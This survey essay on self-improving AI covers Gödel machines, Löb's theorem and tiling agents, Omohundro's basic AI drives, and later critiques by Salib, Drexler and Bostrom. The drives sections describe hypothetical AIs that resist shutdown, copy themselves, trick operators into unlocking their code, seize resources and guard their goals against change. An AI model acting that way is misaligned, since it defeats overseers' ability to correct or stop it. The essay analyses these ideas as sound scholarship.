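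An engineer may be right to change a program because of its results in 1,000 test games, even without a proof that the change will help against future opponents. A Gödel machine can use the same results in a proof, but the theorem it must prove covers the rest of its life, and its axioms may not contain enough about future opponents to prove it. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm kept modifications based on evidence like the engineer's. A Gödel machine could replace its proof requirement with a similar testing rule, but only after proving that the rule would bring it more utility.

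Schmidhuber also describes a looser target theorem that replaces "higher than" with "at least as high as". The machine could then make any change it had proved would not make things worse. It could choose between equally good programs, but it would still need a proof for each change.

### Axioms about a real computer

The machine also needs a correct formal description of its hardware and environment. A false axiom about its opponents can lead a chess machine to play badly, and the effects can be even worse if the axiom makes a definite prediction. For example, an axiom might state that opponents always answer a certain opening with the same move. If an opponent plays a different move and the machine copies this observation from its memory into a proof, the proof will contain a contradiction. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, the machine could then justify any rewrite, even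 one that erases its chess program.

Schmidhuber's remedy is to use probabilities. If the axiom gives the usual reply a probability of 0.98, any other reply is unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom. He suggests treating the hardware the same way, since every physical computer makes occasional errors. If one step in a billion goes wrong, a proof that takes a million steps to write has a 0.1% chance of containing an error, and one that takes a billion steps has a 63% chance. No theorem is then completely certain, and the mechanism that checks proofs has to allow for this. Schmidhuber calls the extension straightforward, but he describes it in only two paragraphs.

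Weaker axioms are less likely to be false, but a machine can prove less from them. If a chess machine assumed only that its environment follows some computable probability distribution, it could hardly prove that searching further ahead would win it more games. Schmidhuber notes that the stronger assumptions researchers make about environments can all be stated formally, since "otherwise we could not write scientific papers about them". But a formally stated assumption can still be false, and the designer has to get the assumptions right before the machine first rewrites itself.

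### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called these "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise such an agent runs into a problem they called the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

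Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write □P for "T has a proof of P". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system T from accepting in general that whatever it has proved is true, although this seems a natural thing to accept. T would have to prove □P → P ("if T can prove P, then P is true") for every statement P, but it can do this only for statements that it can prove anyway. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent, so Gödel's result that T cannot prove its own consistency is a special case.

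The proof uses Gödel's method of constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if T has a proof of S, then P", or □S → P, and assume that T proves □P → P. T can then reason as follows:

1. If T has a proof of S, it also has a proof of □S → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T has a proof of S, it can check that proof, so it also has a proof of □S. Together with □S → P, this gives a proof of P.
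3. So □S implies □P, and by assumption □P implies P. T has therefore proved □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T has proved S. By checking this proof it also proves □S, and P follows.

Now consider an agent that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but runs on a faster computer:

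1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action only if T has a proof that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must show that these actions really will be safe. For each action *a* that the successor might take, it needs to prove "if T has a proof that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can also prove directly that *a* is safe.
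4. It can't do that for every action the successor might consider. Some are unsafe, and others will have safety proofs that only the faster successor has time to find.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal theory T that the action is safe. The agent can prove that its successor follows this rule, but not that following the rule leads to safe actions. It can't even rule out that T will "prove" a plainly dangerous action safe, because that would amount to proving T consistent, which T can't do if it is consistent. The agent would therefore reject a successor identical to itself.

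One workaround is to give the agent a stronger system that consists of T and an extra axiom stating that everything T proves is true. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T alone. But the successor faces the same problem, and can approve only agents that use something weaker than T. If the first agent starts with ten such axioms stacked up, and each generation gives up one, the axioms run out after ten generations. Each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the last, even though self-improvement is supposed to make it better at reasoning.

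### Whether the obstacle applies to the Gödel machine

Commentators disagree about whether a Gödel machine faces this problem. One reason to think it doesn't is that the target theorem compares making a rewrite with not making it. If the rewrite leaves the proof searcher unchanged, later discoveries cancel out of the comparison, as they did for the skipping routine, so the machine needn't prove that they will be good. It also needn't justify running its present program, which continues until a proof triggers a change.

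The comparison is harder when a rewrite changes the proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to justify doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher. Suppose this lets the chess machine find its next rewrite after 50 games instead of 100. Finding it sooner helps only if that rewrite is an improvement. The machine can't predict what the rewrite will be, only that it will come with a proof of its usefulness. To conclude that it will be useful, the machine has to assume that what it proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this in general.

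Schmidhuber answers worries about later rewrites by arguing that any proof of a target theorem already takes them into account. That is correct once the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem may prevent it from finding one. The global optimality theorem still holds because it concerns only rewrites that have passed the test. However, the obstacle probably reduces the number of rewrites that can pass, and it threatens improvements to the searcher, which matter most for recursive self-improvement. Some of these improvements might still have proofs that avoid the general assumption. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle for his implementation.

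### Partial solutions

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources, which is closer to the situation of real computers. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* proposes avoiding infinite sets. It notes that, according to current physics, the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits, and offers agents a logical theory for such a universe that is both consistent and complete, so every statement in it can be proved or disproved. In principle, any question about a finite world can be settled by checking every case. However, 10¹²⁰ bits have 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ possible states, so the proofs an agent needs might exist but be too long for any computer to finish.

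Giving an agent more trust in its successors can cause a different failure, which *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes as the procrastination paradox. For example, an agent might have to press a button at some point, but not at any particular time. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will make sure the button gets pressed eventually, so it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. The paper shows that, in one model based on formal logic, simple approaches either allow this mistake or run into the Löbian obstacle, which stops the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. It discusses partial solutions to both problems.

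In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and other researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It revises these probabilities as it does more computation, and can come to place high confidence in its own later estimates. Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove, so it doesn't forbid this confidence. But turning the method into an agent that reliably approves its successors has been difficult. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists a post called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

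In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that a desirable property will not generally pass from one version of an agent to the next on its own. For example, an agent might preserve its goals because it checks every rewrite carefully. Its successors will keep those goals only if they also inherit the careful checking and whatever it depends on. Demski therefore wants to study whole designs, including those for agents that might gain access to their source code or neural weights.

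### What Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built

The original target theorem sums the rewards from every future time step, which is awkward to calculate inside a running program. In their 2011 paper, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber replaced the time steps with a continuation, a standard programming device that represents what a program will do next. For example, a continuation might specify that the program will run A, then B, and then either C or D depending on the result of B. The machine can write one continuation in which it waits until a chosen time and then makes the rewrite, and another in which it carries on as usual. The new target theorem states that the first has higher expected utility.

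Both calculations still use the machine's current utility function, but they take the model of the environment from the state being evaluated, so they can include what the machine will have learned by the time it reaches that state.

They proposed two ways of looking for a proof. The machine could start with a candidate rewrite, such as an existing compiler optimisation, and try continuing with and without it on a copy of its own memory until it had determined which was better or time ran out. Or it could generate theorems from its axioms and check whether any of them was a target theorem. The two methods can be combined in various ways, so they called the result a family of implementations.

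They had one part working, a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) for a new programming language designed for self-reference. They described no rewrite that the system had proved useful. "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", a book chapter, followed in 2012. In October 2013 Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the implementation was still in progress, though he thought the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time had been solved.

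Steunebrink's system, Sleight, translates programs from Scheme, a form of Lisp, and runs them on a virtual machine whose internal state they can read and change, including their own source code, variable values and the record of which functions are running. A program can cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. Steunebrink contrasted this with a machine that can change itself freely, but only at two o'clock every morning. On an average desktop computer of the time, a Sleight program had about 50 million chances a second to start inspecting itself.

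Earlier self-inspecting versions of Lisp used a "reflective tower" of interpreters, each running the one below it, in theory without end. A program could change how its own instructions worked by moving up a level. Steunebrink objected that an infinite tower leaves the meaning of the instructions circular or without a foundation. Sleight has a single interpreter and a stack of saved states, which he called a "reflective bungalow". A system with a definite bottom layer is also much easier to describe in axioms.

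Sleight still lacked that description. Steunebrink was working on encoding the rules for how each instruction changes the system, in a form that a program running on Sleight could use. These rules correspond to the Gödel machine's hardware axioms, and it can't prove a target theorem without them. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally assume that the system they reason about doesn't change, but here that system would include the prover itself, which changes as it runs. By default, Sleight pauses a process while another inspects it, but it also lets a process inspect itself as it changes.

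Steunebrink doubted that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for it to improve. He thought people might have to raise AI systems much as they raise children, testing and correcting them regularly. He was therefore also working on AERA, a system designed to grow from a small initial program under this kind of supervision.

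## The 2008 drives argument and what it took from earlier work

Steunebrink worked on how to make a machine that can inspect and change itself. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) asked what such a machine would do with that ability. He was also trying to build one, at a company in Palo Alto called Self-Aware Systems. But he meant his conclusions to cover almost any capable AI, including systems not designed to improve themselves.

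Omohundro (2007) posted a version of *The Basic AI Drives* on his website in November and presented it in Memphis the following March, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. His example is a robot that plays chess. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, it will break into other machines, copy itself, resist attempts to switch it off, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours, because they follow from pursuing a goal. He calls the tendencies behind them "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

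### The argument in steps

The paper is informal, but its argument has these steps:

1. An AI has goals, and it takes the actions it expects to serve them best. Any reasonably sophisticated AI can predict some of the consequences of what it does.
2. Some of the available actions change the AI itself, either its software or its hardware.
3. An improvement makes every later action more effective, so it can be worth more than almost anything else the AI could do. A harmful change lasts just as long.
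4. The AI will therefore study itself carefully before it changes anything. If it has no good model of itself, it will build one.
5. Later versions of the AI will change themselves too. To make sure that they serve its present goals, the AI will state those goals explicitly, as a utility function that settles conflicts between them.
6. It will remove inconsistencies in its preferences, since these can cost it resources and bring nothing in return.
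7. It will protect the utility function from change, and protect whatever measures its success from tampering.
8. It will protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently, because almost any goal is easier to achieve that way.

The early steps of the argument are about programs. Omohundro writes of a system altering "its own software", and his abstract lists the drive of goal-seeking systems to "model their own operation" before their drive to improve. He then considers whether somebody could stop the process by locking up the hardware and keeping the system ignorant of how to reach its machine code. He argues that an intelligent system would treat the lock as another problem to solve. It might alter the surrounding software that protects its code, or persuade or trick its operator into making the changes.

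Designers could instead give the system an aversion to changing its machine code, but it could still improve without doing so. It might build a better version of itself, which is Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine. It might also pass calculations to external "assistants" or hire someone else to do what it wants. Or it might write an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out, and from then on change only the instructions. People already improve themselves through methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy without understanding what Omohundro calls their mental "machine code", and he puts the self-improvement industry at $8.5 billion.

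The motive in step 3 is stronger the longer the AI expects to go on acting. Suppose a chess program scores an average of 0.50 points a game, and could raise this to 0.51 by spending the time of 100 games finding an improvement. If it has time for N more games, it scores 0.51 × (N − 100) points by improving itself and 0.50 × N by carrying on, so it scores more by improving itself only if N is more than 5,100. With time for 100,000 games it would gain 949 points, and with time for 1,000 it would score 41 fewer. Omohundro describes the benefits of self-improvement as lasting for ever, so he has the long-running case in mind. An AI with one short task, and no goals beyond it, has a much weaker reason to redesign itself.

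### Circular preferences

Step 6 relies on a result from economics, which Omohundro usually introduced with a story about driving. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (September 2007) describes someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Each preference is reasonable by itself, but a driver who acts on all three will keep circling the bay.

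Suppose each journey costs $10 in fuel, and the driver always thinks the better city is worth the money. After three journeys they are back in Palo Alto with $30 less, and still want to leave for San Francisco. No utility function could produce these choices, because it would have to satisfy

U(San Francisco) > U(Palo Alto)
U(Berkeley) > U(San Francisco)
U(Palo Alto) > U(Berkeley)

Together, these preferences would require the utility of Palo Alto to be greater than itself. A driver with a utility function might instead assign the three cities utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and would then drive to the city with the highest utility and stay there.

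Probabilities can be inconsistent too. A gambler might think that each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning. A bookmaker could then sell them a 60-cent ticket on each horse that pays $1 if that horse wins. The gambler would willingly buy both, spending $1.20 to collect $1 whichever horse wins. Omohundro calls such a weakness a vulnerability, meaning that it uses up an agent's resources without any benefit by the agent's own standards.

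Omohundro's version of the expected utility theorem states that an agent without vulnerabilities must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a version in the 1940s for known probabilities, such as those of a roulette wheel. Later economists and statisticians extended it to cases like horse races, where people's estimates differ. These earlier proofs started from axioms that a rational person should accept. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey any given set of axioms, so he reworked the proof to show how much space, time, matter and usable energy an agent would lose by violating them.

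He also needed a reason to think that AIs would correct such faults when animals often don't. A male bird once mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution would have favoured males that ignored such bumpers if they had been common, but it removes only the weaknesses that something is exploiting at the time. A self-improving system could search its own design for weaknesses that nothing had exploited yet.

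The theorem doesn't determine which preference to drop from a circular set. The driver could stop wasting fuel by dropping any one of the three. Dropping the preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley makes Berkeley the best choice, dropping San Francisco over Palo Alto makes Palo Alto best, and dropping Berkeley over San Francisco makes San Francisco best. So if an AI starts with inconsistent goals, its designers can predict that it will make them consistent, but not which goals will result. Omohundro told an audience at the Foresight Vision Weekend in November 2007 that many AI systems of the day had no explicit utility function. If people didn't choose one, he said, the systems would do it themselves, and "we don't get to say what it is".

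Omohundro also considers how an inconsistent system would come to repair itself when it must judge the repair by its faulty preferences. He argues that it needs only some parts that can roughly evaluate the consequences of its actions and weigh them against its goals, because those parts will try to extend their influence over the rest. He therefore describes self-modification as a one-way street towards greater rationality, with two exceptions. A system might give resources to another agent whose welfare it values, even if losing computing power made its own decisions worse. And a system with false beliefs might make a change that turns out better or worse than it expected.

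### Goals that survive the rewriting

Omohundro uses the book-loving agent in the 2008 paper to show why an AI would protect its goals so carefully. If an arsonist altered the agent's utility function so that it enjoyed burning books, it would destroy what it used to collect, which by its original standards is worse than being destroyed itself. Omohundro expects AIs to keep several copies of the utility function and to use error-correcting codes against accidental damage and encryption against deliberate damage. He thinks they would be most vulnerable while modifying themselves, and compares this to the way programs attack protected software by posing as updates.

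An AI can only guard its goals in this way if it knows what they are. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of the Memphis presentation, Omohundro (2009) observes that the first builders may leave a system's goals "buried" in an algorithm. A chess program might prefer sharp, attacking games only because its search routine looks at attacking moves first. A faster routine that looked at moves in a different order would remove that preference, even if nobody intended it to. To keep the preference, the program would have to identify it and record it before replacing the routine.

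The paper lists three situations in which a rational system might change its utility function. In the first, the utility function refers to itself, as in "the total time for which my stored utility function is zero". The system maximises this by setting the stored function to zero, after which it has no reason to do anything. In the second, the utility function takes up a large share of the system's memory, and the system could free some of it by deleting a part of the function it never expects to use. The third, which Carl Shulman suggested to Omohundro, involves threats. An agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, and can prove to its enemies that it has done so, may deter them and never have to take revenge. Omohundro considers the first two situations unlikely in practice.

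A system could also leave its goals alone but tamper with how it measures them. Suppose a chess machine has the goal of winning as many games as possible, and counts its wins in a register, a small store of memory. It could easily add a million to the register, but it would use its model of the world to predict that this would win no extra games, and so leave the register alone. If its designers had instead told it to make the number in the register as large as possible, adding a million would achieve that goal. Omohundro concludes that a system able to modify itself needs to represent what its designers want to happen in the world, not a signal that usually goes with it.

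A machine's reasons to protect itself and gather resources are much easier to explain. A chess machine can't win games once it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. More computers, energy and time would help it win more games. Most resources are in space, which is why Omohundro told the Summit, "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." Both arguments apply even to a machine that can't change its own program, provided it can foresee the consequences of its actions.

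### From automatic programming to every AI

Omohundro's talks in the autumn of 2007 present the argument in a different order and are the best evidence of where it came from. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), given that October, begins with software failures. An Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because a program tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. A widely used formula for estimating the cost of software implied that programmers on a million-line project produced about nine lines of working code a day. Omohundro had also worked on a parallel programming language called pSather, where about 30 lines of code contained a fault that appeared only if events happened in a rare order. Fifteen researchers and graduate students looked at that code over six months before one of them noticed the fault. The experience convinced him that people should not be the ones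 to decide whether code is correct.

Omohundro proposed having machines write software, which researchers called automatic programming or software synthesis. Such a system would take as input an exact statement of the problem, the probabilities of the different cases it would have to solve, and a description of the hardware. It would produce a program with the shortest possible average running time, along with a proof that the program was correct. A proof can show that a program sorts every list correctly, but the program's average speed depends on which lists it receives and how the computer's memory behaves. Omohundro wanted the system to learn about these from experience.

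The system would also have to decide how to divide its effort, which Omohundro treated as a problem in economics. Suppose two programs share 40 megabytes of memory. With s megabytes, the first takes 900/s seconds and the second takes 100/s. An even split takes 45 + 5 = 50 seconds. An extra megabyte would then save the first program about 2.25 seconds and the second about 0.25, so the system should move memory to the first. The best split gives the first program 30 megabytes and the second 10, for a total of 30 + 10 = 40 seconds. An extra megabyte would then save each program about one second. Omohundro called this equality the resource balance principle, and he applied it to learning time, stored theorems, and even the relative size of the heart and lungs.

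Thinking uses resources, so a system has to decide how much to think, and it could go on thinking about that forever. Omohundro argues that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. Good had similarly argued in 1965 that a rational agent must take into account the resources that theorising uses.

He defined a self-improving system as one that applies all this to itself. It has formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons with and the hardware it runs on. It learns by monitoring itself as it runs, reasons about possible changes, and can "change every aspect" of itself. He said that no such system existed yet, though he knew of at least five groups working on one.

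He turns to other kinds of AI only in the last part of the talk. He imagines his listeners dismissing self-improvement as an obscure idea that interests a few start-ups, and replies that any AI will try to become self-improving once it is powerful enough, because an improvement makes all its later actions more effective. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the longer paper behind the talks, Omohundro (2007) lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Self-improvement isn't on this list, because it produces the drives. The 2008 paper makes self-improvement the first drive and drops creativity.

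The order in which he presented the ideas suggests, but doesn't prove, how he came to them. He described a particular kind of machine, worked out how it would behave, and then argued that other machines would turn into it. He might well have opened with software bugs because he was speaking at a computer systems colloquium, whatever he had thought of first. But he was building a self-improving system at the time, and Hall had named him in 2007 among the few researchers still interested in automatic programming. Automatic programming is therefore a documented source of what he meant by a self-improving system. It probably also suggested step 4, in which an AI studies itself before making a change.

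### Lenat, Yudkowsky, Good and Schmidhuber

The 2008 paper has 14 references, more than half of them about economics, psychology or biology. The list includes an article by Lenat and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, but nothing by Schmidhuber, Hutter or Good.

Omohundro cites Lenat for EURISKO, the only existing AI program whose behaviour he describes. He dates it to 1976, the year Lenat completed AM. He describes a rule that took credit for other rules' ideas, which must be H59. The example follows passages on drug addiction, forged money and cheating in school tests, and supports the claim in step 7 that an AI must protect its measure of success. The citation documents a link to Lenat, but only for this narrow purpose. The passage doesn't mention EURISKO's attempts to edit its control code, which always introduced bugs and would have been awkward for an argument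 that AIs will improve themselves. Omohundro could answer that EURISKO was nowhere near powerful enough for the argument to apply.

The 2008 paper cites Yudkowsky's chapter for one sentence in its conclusion, which credits him with calling for "friendly AI". Omohundro was on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and spoke after him at the institute's 2007 Summit. The paper's acknowledgements thank Yudkowsky, along with Hall, Goertzel and Shulman. At the Summit, Omohundro defined a self-improving AI as one that "understands its own behavior" and can make changes to itself. Yudkowsky had defined a seed AI very similarly, as an AI designed for self-understanding and self-modification, and given the contact between the two men, Omohundro's definition probably owes something to his. However, the transcripts of Omohundro's Summit, Stanford and Memphis talks never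 use the term "seed AI", and he starts from a different point. A seed AI begins as a feeble mind that its programmers must help at every stage, while Omohundro's AI is already capable enough to foresee the benefits of improving itself.

Good's influence is easy to document but limited. Omohundro read out the passage on the intelligence explosion in all three autumn talks, remarking at the Summit that "Eliezer" had already mentioned it. Each time he left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He used the passage to show that the subject mattered. The drives argument doesn't depend on an explosion, and would work just as well if each improvement were small and took years, as long as it was worth making.

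Omohundro also acknowledged Hutter's work, telling the Stanford audience that Hutter's 2002 algorithm gave researchers "an intellectual framework" for thinking about self-improvement, though it was not directly practical. However, Hutter's search procedure can't change itself, unlike the system in Omohundro's definition, which can change every part of itself.

In that respect his definition is closer to the Gödel machine, whose starting axioms, as Schmidhuber writes, describe the utility function, the hardware and the entire initial code. Both authors also have the system use its current utility function to judge a change to that function. The lever-pressing Gödel machine that deletes its utility function to save resources is similar to Omohundro's second exception, in which a system deletes part of its utility function to save memory.

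Omohundro had probably heard of the Gödel machine by 2007, but the evidence suggests that his drives argument only resembles it and doesn't build on it. He knew the work of Hutter, who had been in Schmidhuber's research group, and the book that contains Yudkowsky's chapter also has one by Schmidhuber on Gödel machines. But the Stanford talk gives separate reasons for most of the models in Omohundro's definition, because a program that writes provably correct code needs a description of its hardware, an exact language for stating problems, and a logic for its proofs. He took utility functions from economics. Schmidhuber's usual formula also adds up reward inputs, which makes it much like the chess machine that tries to increase the number in its register, a mistake Omohundro warns designers about. Schmidhuber's name doesn't appear in the Summit, Stanford or Memphis transcripts.

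### Economics and the claim that architecture does not matter

Omohundro himself emphasises von Neumann as a source. He writes in the abstract of the longer 2007 paper that self-improvement makes systems "converge to an architecture" that arises from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In every talk he introduces the rational agent of economic theory, and in the three from autumn 2007 he notes the irony that it describes people badly. He expected it to describe AIs much better. Von Neumann's work contributes more to steps 5 to 8 than any other source.

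Omohundro also said repeatedly that the argument applied to more than one kind of program. He told the Summit that AI researchers were using neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers, and that self-improvement would push all these systems in the same direction. In Memphis, he said he didn't care whether a system was built from neural networks, production systems (collections of if-then rules), theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The 2008 paper adds expert systems, fuzzy logic and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other), and its abstract refers to AI systems "of any design".

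These statements count strongly against the idea that he just assumed AI would consist of legible symbolic code. He had plenty of opportunity to restrict the argument to systems like his own, and did the opposite. But although he says the architecture a system starts with doesn't matter, he has definite views on where it will end up. He says it will represent its preferences as a utility function and its beliefs as probabilities, and keep the two separate so that it never confuses what it wants with what is true. It will also have a detailed model of itself and explicit goals, and it will know where those goals are stored. A neural network that followed this path would end up with several of the properties that McCarthy and Yudkowsky wanted to design in from the start.

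Economics alone can't explain why Omohundro expected AIs to write their utility functions down, because the expected utility theorem describes an agent's choices and not its internal workings. A driver who always goes straight to Berkeley and stays there behaves as if maximising a utility function, but may never have thought of one. Omohundro told the Foresight audience that using a utility function puts little burden on a system and rules out circular preferences. His other reason, step 5, is that the AI will rewrite itself, and a goal hidden in the old code may not survive. That reason comes from thinking about programs that edit programs, and can't have come from von Neumann, whose agents never rewrite themselves.

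### The designs side by side

The questions in the opening section were what a self-rewriting system reads, what justifies a change, and what stays fixed. Hutter's algorithm doesn't rewrite itself, but it is in the table because Omohundro used it as a framework.

| Design | What it reads | What justifies a change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics, in labelled slots, and some of its own Lisp code | Good results after trying the change | A small body of protected code |
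| Seed AI | Its source code, and a model of its own thinking | An understanding of what each part is for, with proof as a later hope | Its aim of benefiting people, but not any mistakes in how the programmers stated it |
| Hutter's algorithm | A specification of the problem, and possible proofs | A proof that another program gives the same answers within a lower time bound | The search procedure |
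| Gödel machine (Schmidhuber) | A formal description of its hardware and entire initial code | A proof that the change raises expected utility | No part of the software, though the current utility function judges each change |
| Self-improving system, 2007 (Omohundro) | Formal models of its program, language, logic and hardware | Higher expected utility, with proofs that new code is correct | The utility function |
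| Any advanced AI, 2008 (Omohundro) | Whatever model of itself it has or can learn | A prediction that the change will serve its present goals | The utility function, with three exceptions |

The two rows for Omohundro differ most in what the system reads. The designers of his 2007 system supply it with formal models, while the 2008 AI may start with no model of itself and have to learn one "through learning and study". Its justification is also weaker, because a prediction can be wrong in ways that a proof from true axioms can't. The 2008 argument covers more systems because it assumes less about them, but it doesn't explain how a system not made of readable code would get a model good enough to rely on.

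The entries under "what stays fixed" also mean different things. In EURISKO, the programmers protected part of the code after H59 made the need clear. For Omohundro, the AI itself protects its utility function, because any change would be a disaster by its present standards. In *Energy encryption*, a blog post written during the 2007 Summit, Linksvayer found this slightly funny, because the Singularity Institute, which had organised the event, was asking how an AI could modify itself without losing track of its original goals. If Omohundro was right, the AI would take care of that. Linksvayer admitted that this reading was probably too simple, and soon added a rough paraphrase of Yudkowsky's response, which was that Omohundro was probably right about goal preservation but existing decision theory did not work well for agents that improve themselves.

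The two positions are compatible. Omohundro argued that an AI has a reason to try to keep its goals, and Yudkowsky wanted a proof that it would succeed. A chess machine may try to ensure that every later version has the goal of winning, check each change as carefully as it can, and still install one that subtly alters what it counts as a win. Omohundro's argument implies that such a mistake would be very serious, because the altered version would protect its new goal as carefully as the earlier version protected the original.

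## Whether the drives argument needs a readable program

Omohundro meant his 2008 argument to cover neural networks as well as programs that people write by hand. In one step of the argument, however, the AI studies itself carefully before it changes anything. A system made of readable code could do this by reading its code. A neural network might have access to all its weights and still be unable to predict the effect of changing some of them. Some writers think this difficulty removes much of an AI's reason to improve itself, and others think it makes little difference.

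### What an opaque AI would be missing

Suppose a neural network has learned to play chess and can also make plans about the world outside the game. Unlike the readable chess program, it has no separate search routine or scoring rule to find, check or copy. Whatever makes it prefer winning is somewhere in its weights, mixed with everything else it has learned. Omohundro expected an AI to write down its goals as a utility function before it rewrote itself, but this network would first have to discover what its goals were.

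Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, concludes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI like this would usually choose not to improve itself. He builds on an argument made by people who fear advanced AI, that a very capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous to its makers. He points out that this is just as true when the maker is another AI.

An AI may be no better than people at giving another AI the goals it intends, even though it could copy into its successor the formula that programmers wrote to reward it during training. Salib's example is an AI that makes paperclips. If its formula rewards an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with its own copy will compete with the original for metal. The two could share a single formula and a single score, but training doesn't reliably give an AI the goal that the formula describes.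 The first AI might have come to value bending metal into paperclip shapes, because it was bending metal whenever it was rewarded. Its successor might find that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The first AI would then regard its successor as a failure, even though the successor made more paperclips.

Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests in a virtual environment. Each chest took one key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key was useful. The researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys it could reach before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. This was a small system with a simple task, so it is weak evidence about how often a capable AI would end up with the wrong goal. But the experiment shows that a learned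 goal can differ from the rewarded one without anybody noticing until circumstances change.

To pass on its real goals, an AI would have to find them, and Salib describes them as "spread chaotically across billions of parameters", or weights. Working out what a network's weights mean is called interpretability, and people had not solved it either. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, Salib doubted that an AI improving itself gradually could catch its goals drifting in time to stop, unless it had solved interpretability and could monitor the relevant weights. By the time the change was obvious, the altered AI would want to keep its new goals.

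In Omohundro's argument, the AI can both improve itself and preserve its goals because it understands what it is changing. Without that understanding, the two drives conflict, because an AI that cares about its goals has a reason to avoid improving itself.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had a different reason for doubting the idea of an AI that edits itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI improves through research and development, and that specialised systems would gradually take over tasks such as designing networks and testing the results. The process would be recursive, because better tools would speed up the development of the next ones, but no system in it would need goals of its own or an understanding of its own program.

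If Drexler was right, rapid improvement could happen without the drives, but an agent with its own goals, if somebody built one, might still have them. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) list systems of services like Drexler's among the main alternatives to modelling AI as an agent, and mention the concern that agency might emerge in them anyway.

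### Changing later behaviour without reading the program

The argument that an AI doesn't need a readable program starts from a broader definition of self-modification. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, count as self-modification any action that changes how an agent will choose its later actions. A robot that plugs itself into a terminal and patches its code has modified itself, and so has a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. On this definition, an AI could also modify itself by arranging to be retrained, and it could get much the same result by persuading engineers to build it a successor. It would need some idea of the consequences, but it could learn that from experience, just as most people know what coffee does to them without knowing how it acts on the brain.

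*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restates the drives argument with almost no reference to programs. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and he points out that most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

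Bostrom argues for each instrumental goal from its usefulness, so his argument depends little on how an agent works inside. He allows that a superintelligent agent might be opaque to human analysis in some respects, but people could still predict some of its behavior from the reasons that almost any agent in its situation would have.

However, an agent that is opaque to people might still understand itself well. Salib's AI is opaque to itself, a case Bostrom doesn't discuss. Bostrom imagines advanced software agents that swap memories, download skills and radically alter their own cognitive architecture, which would be reckless unless they could predict the effects.

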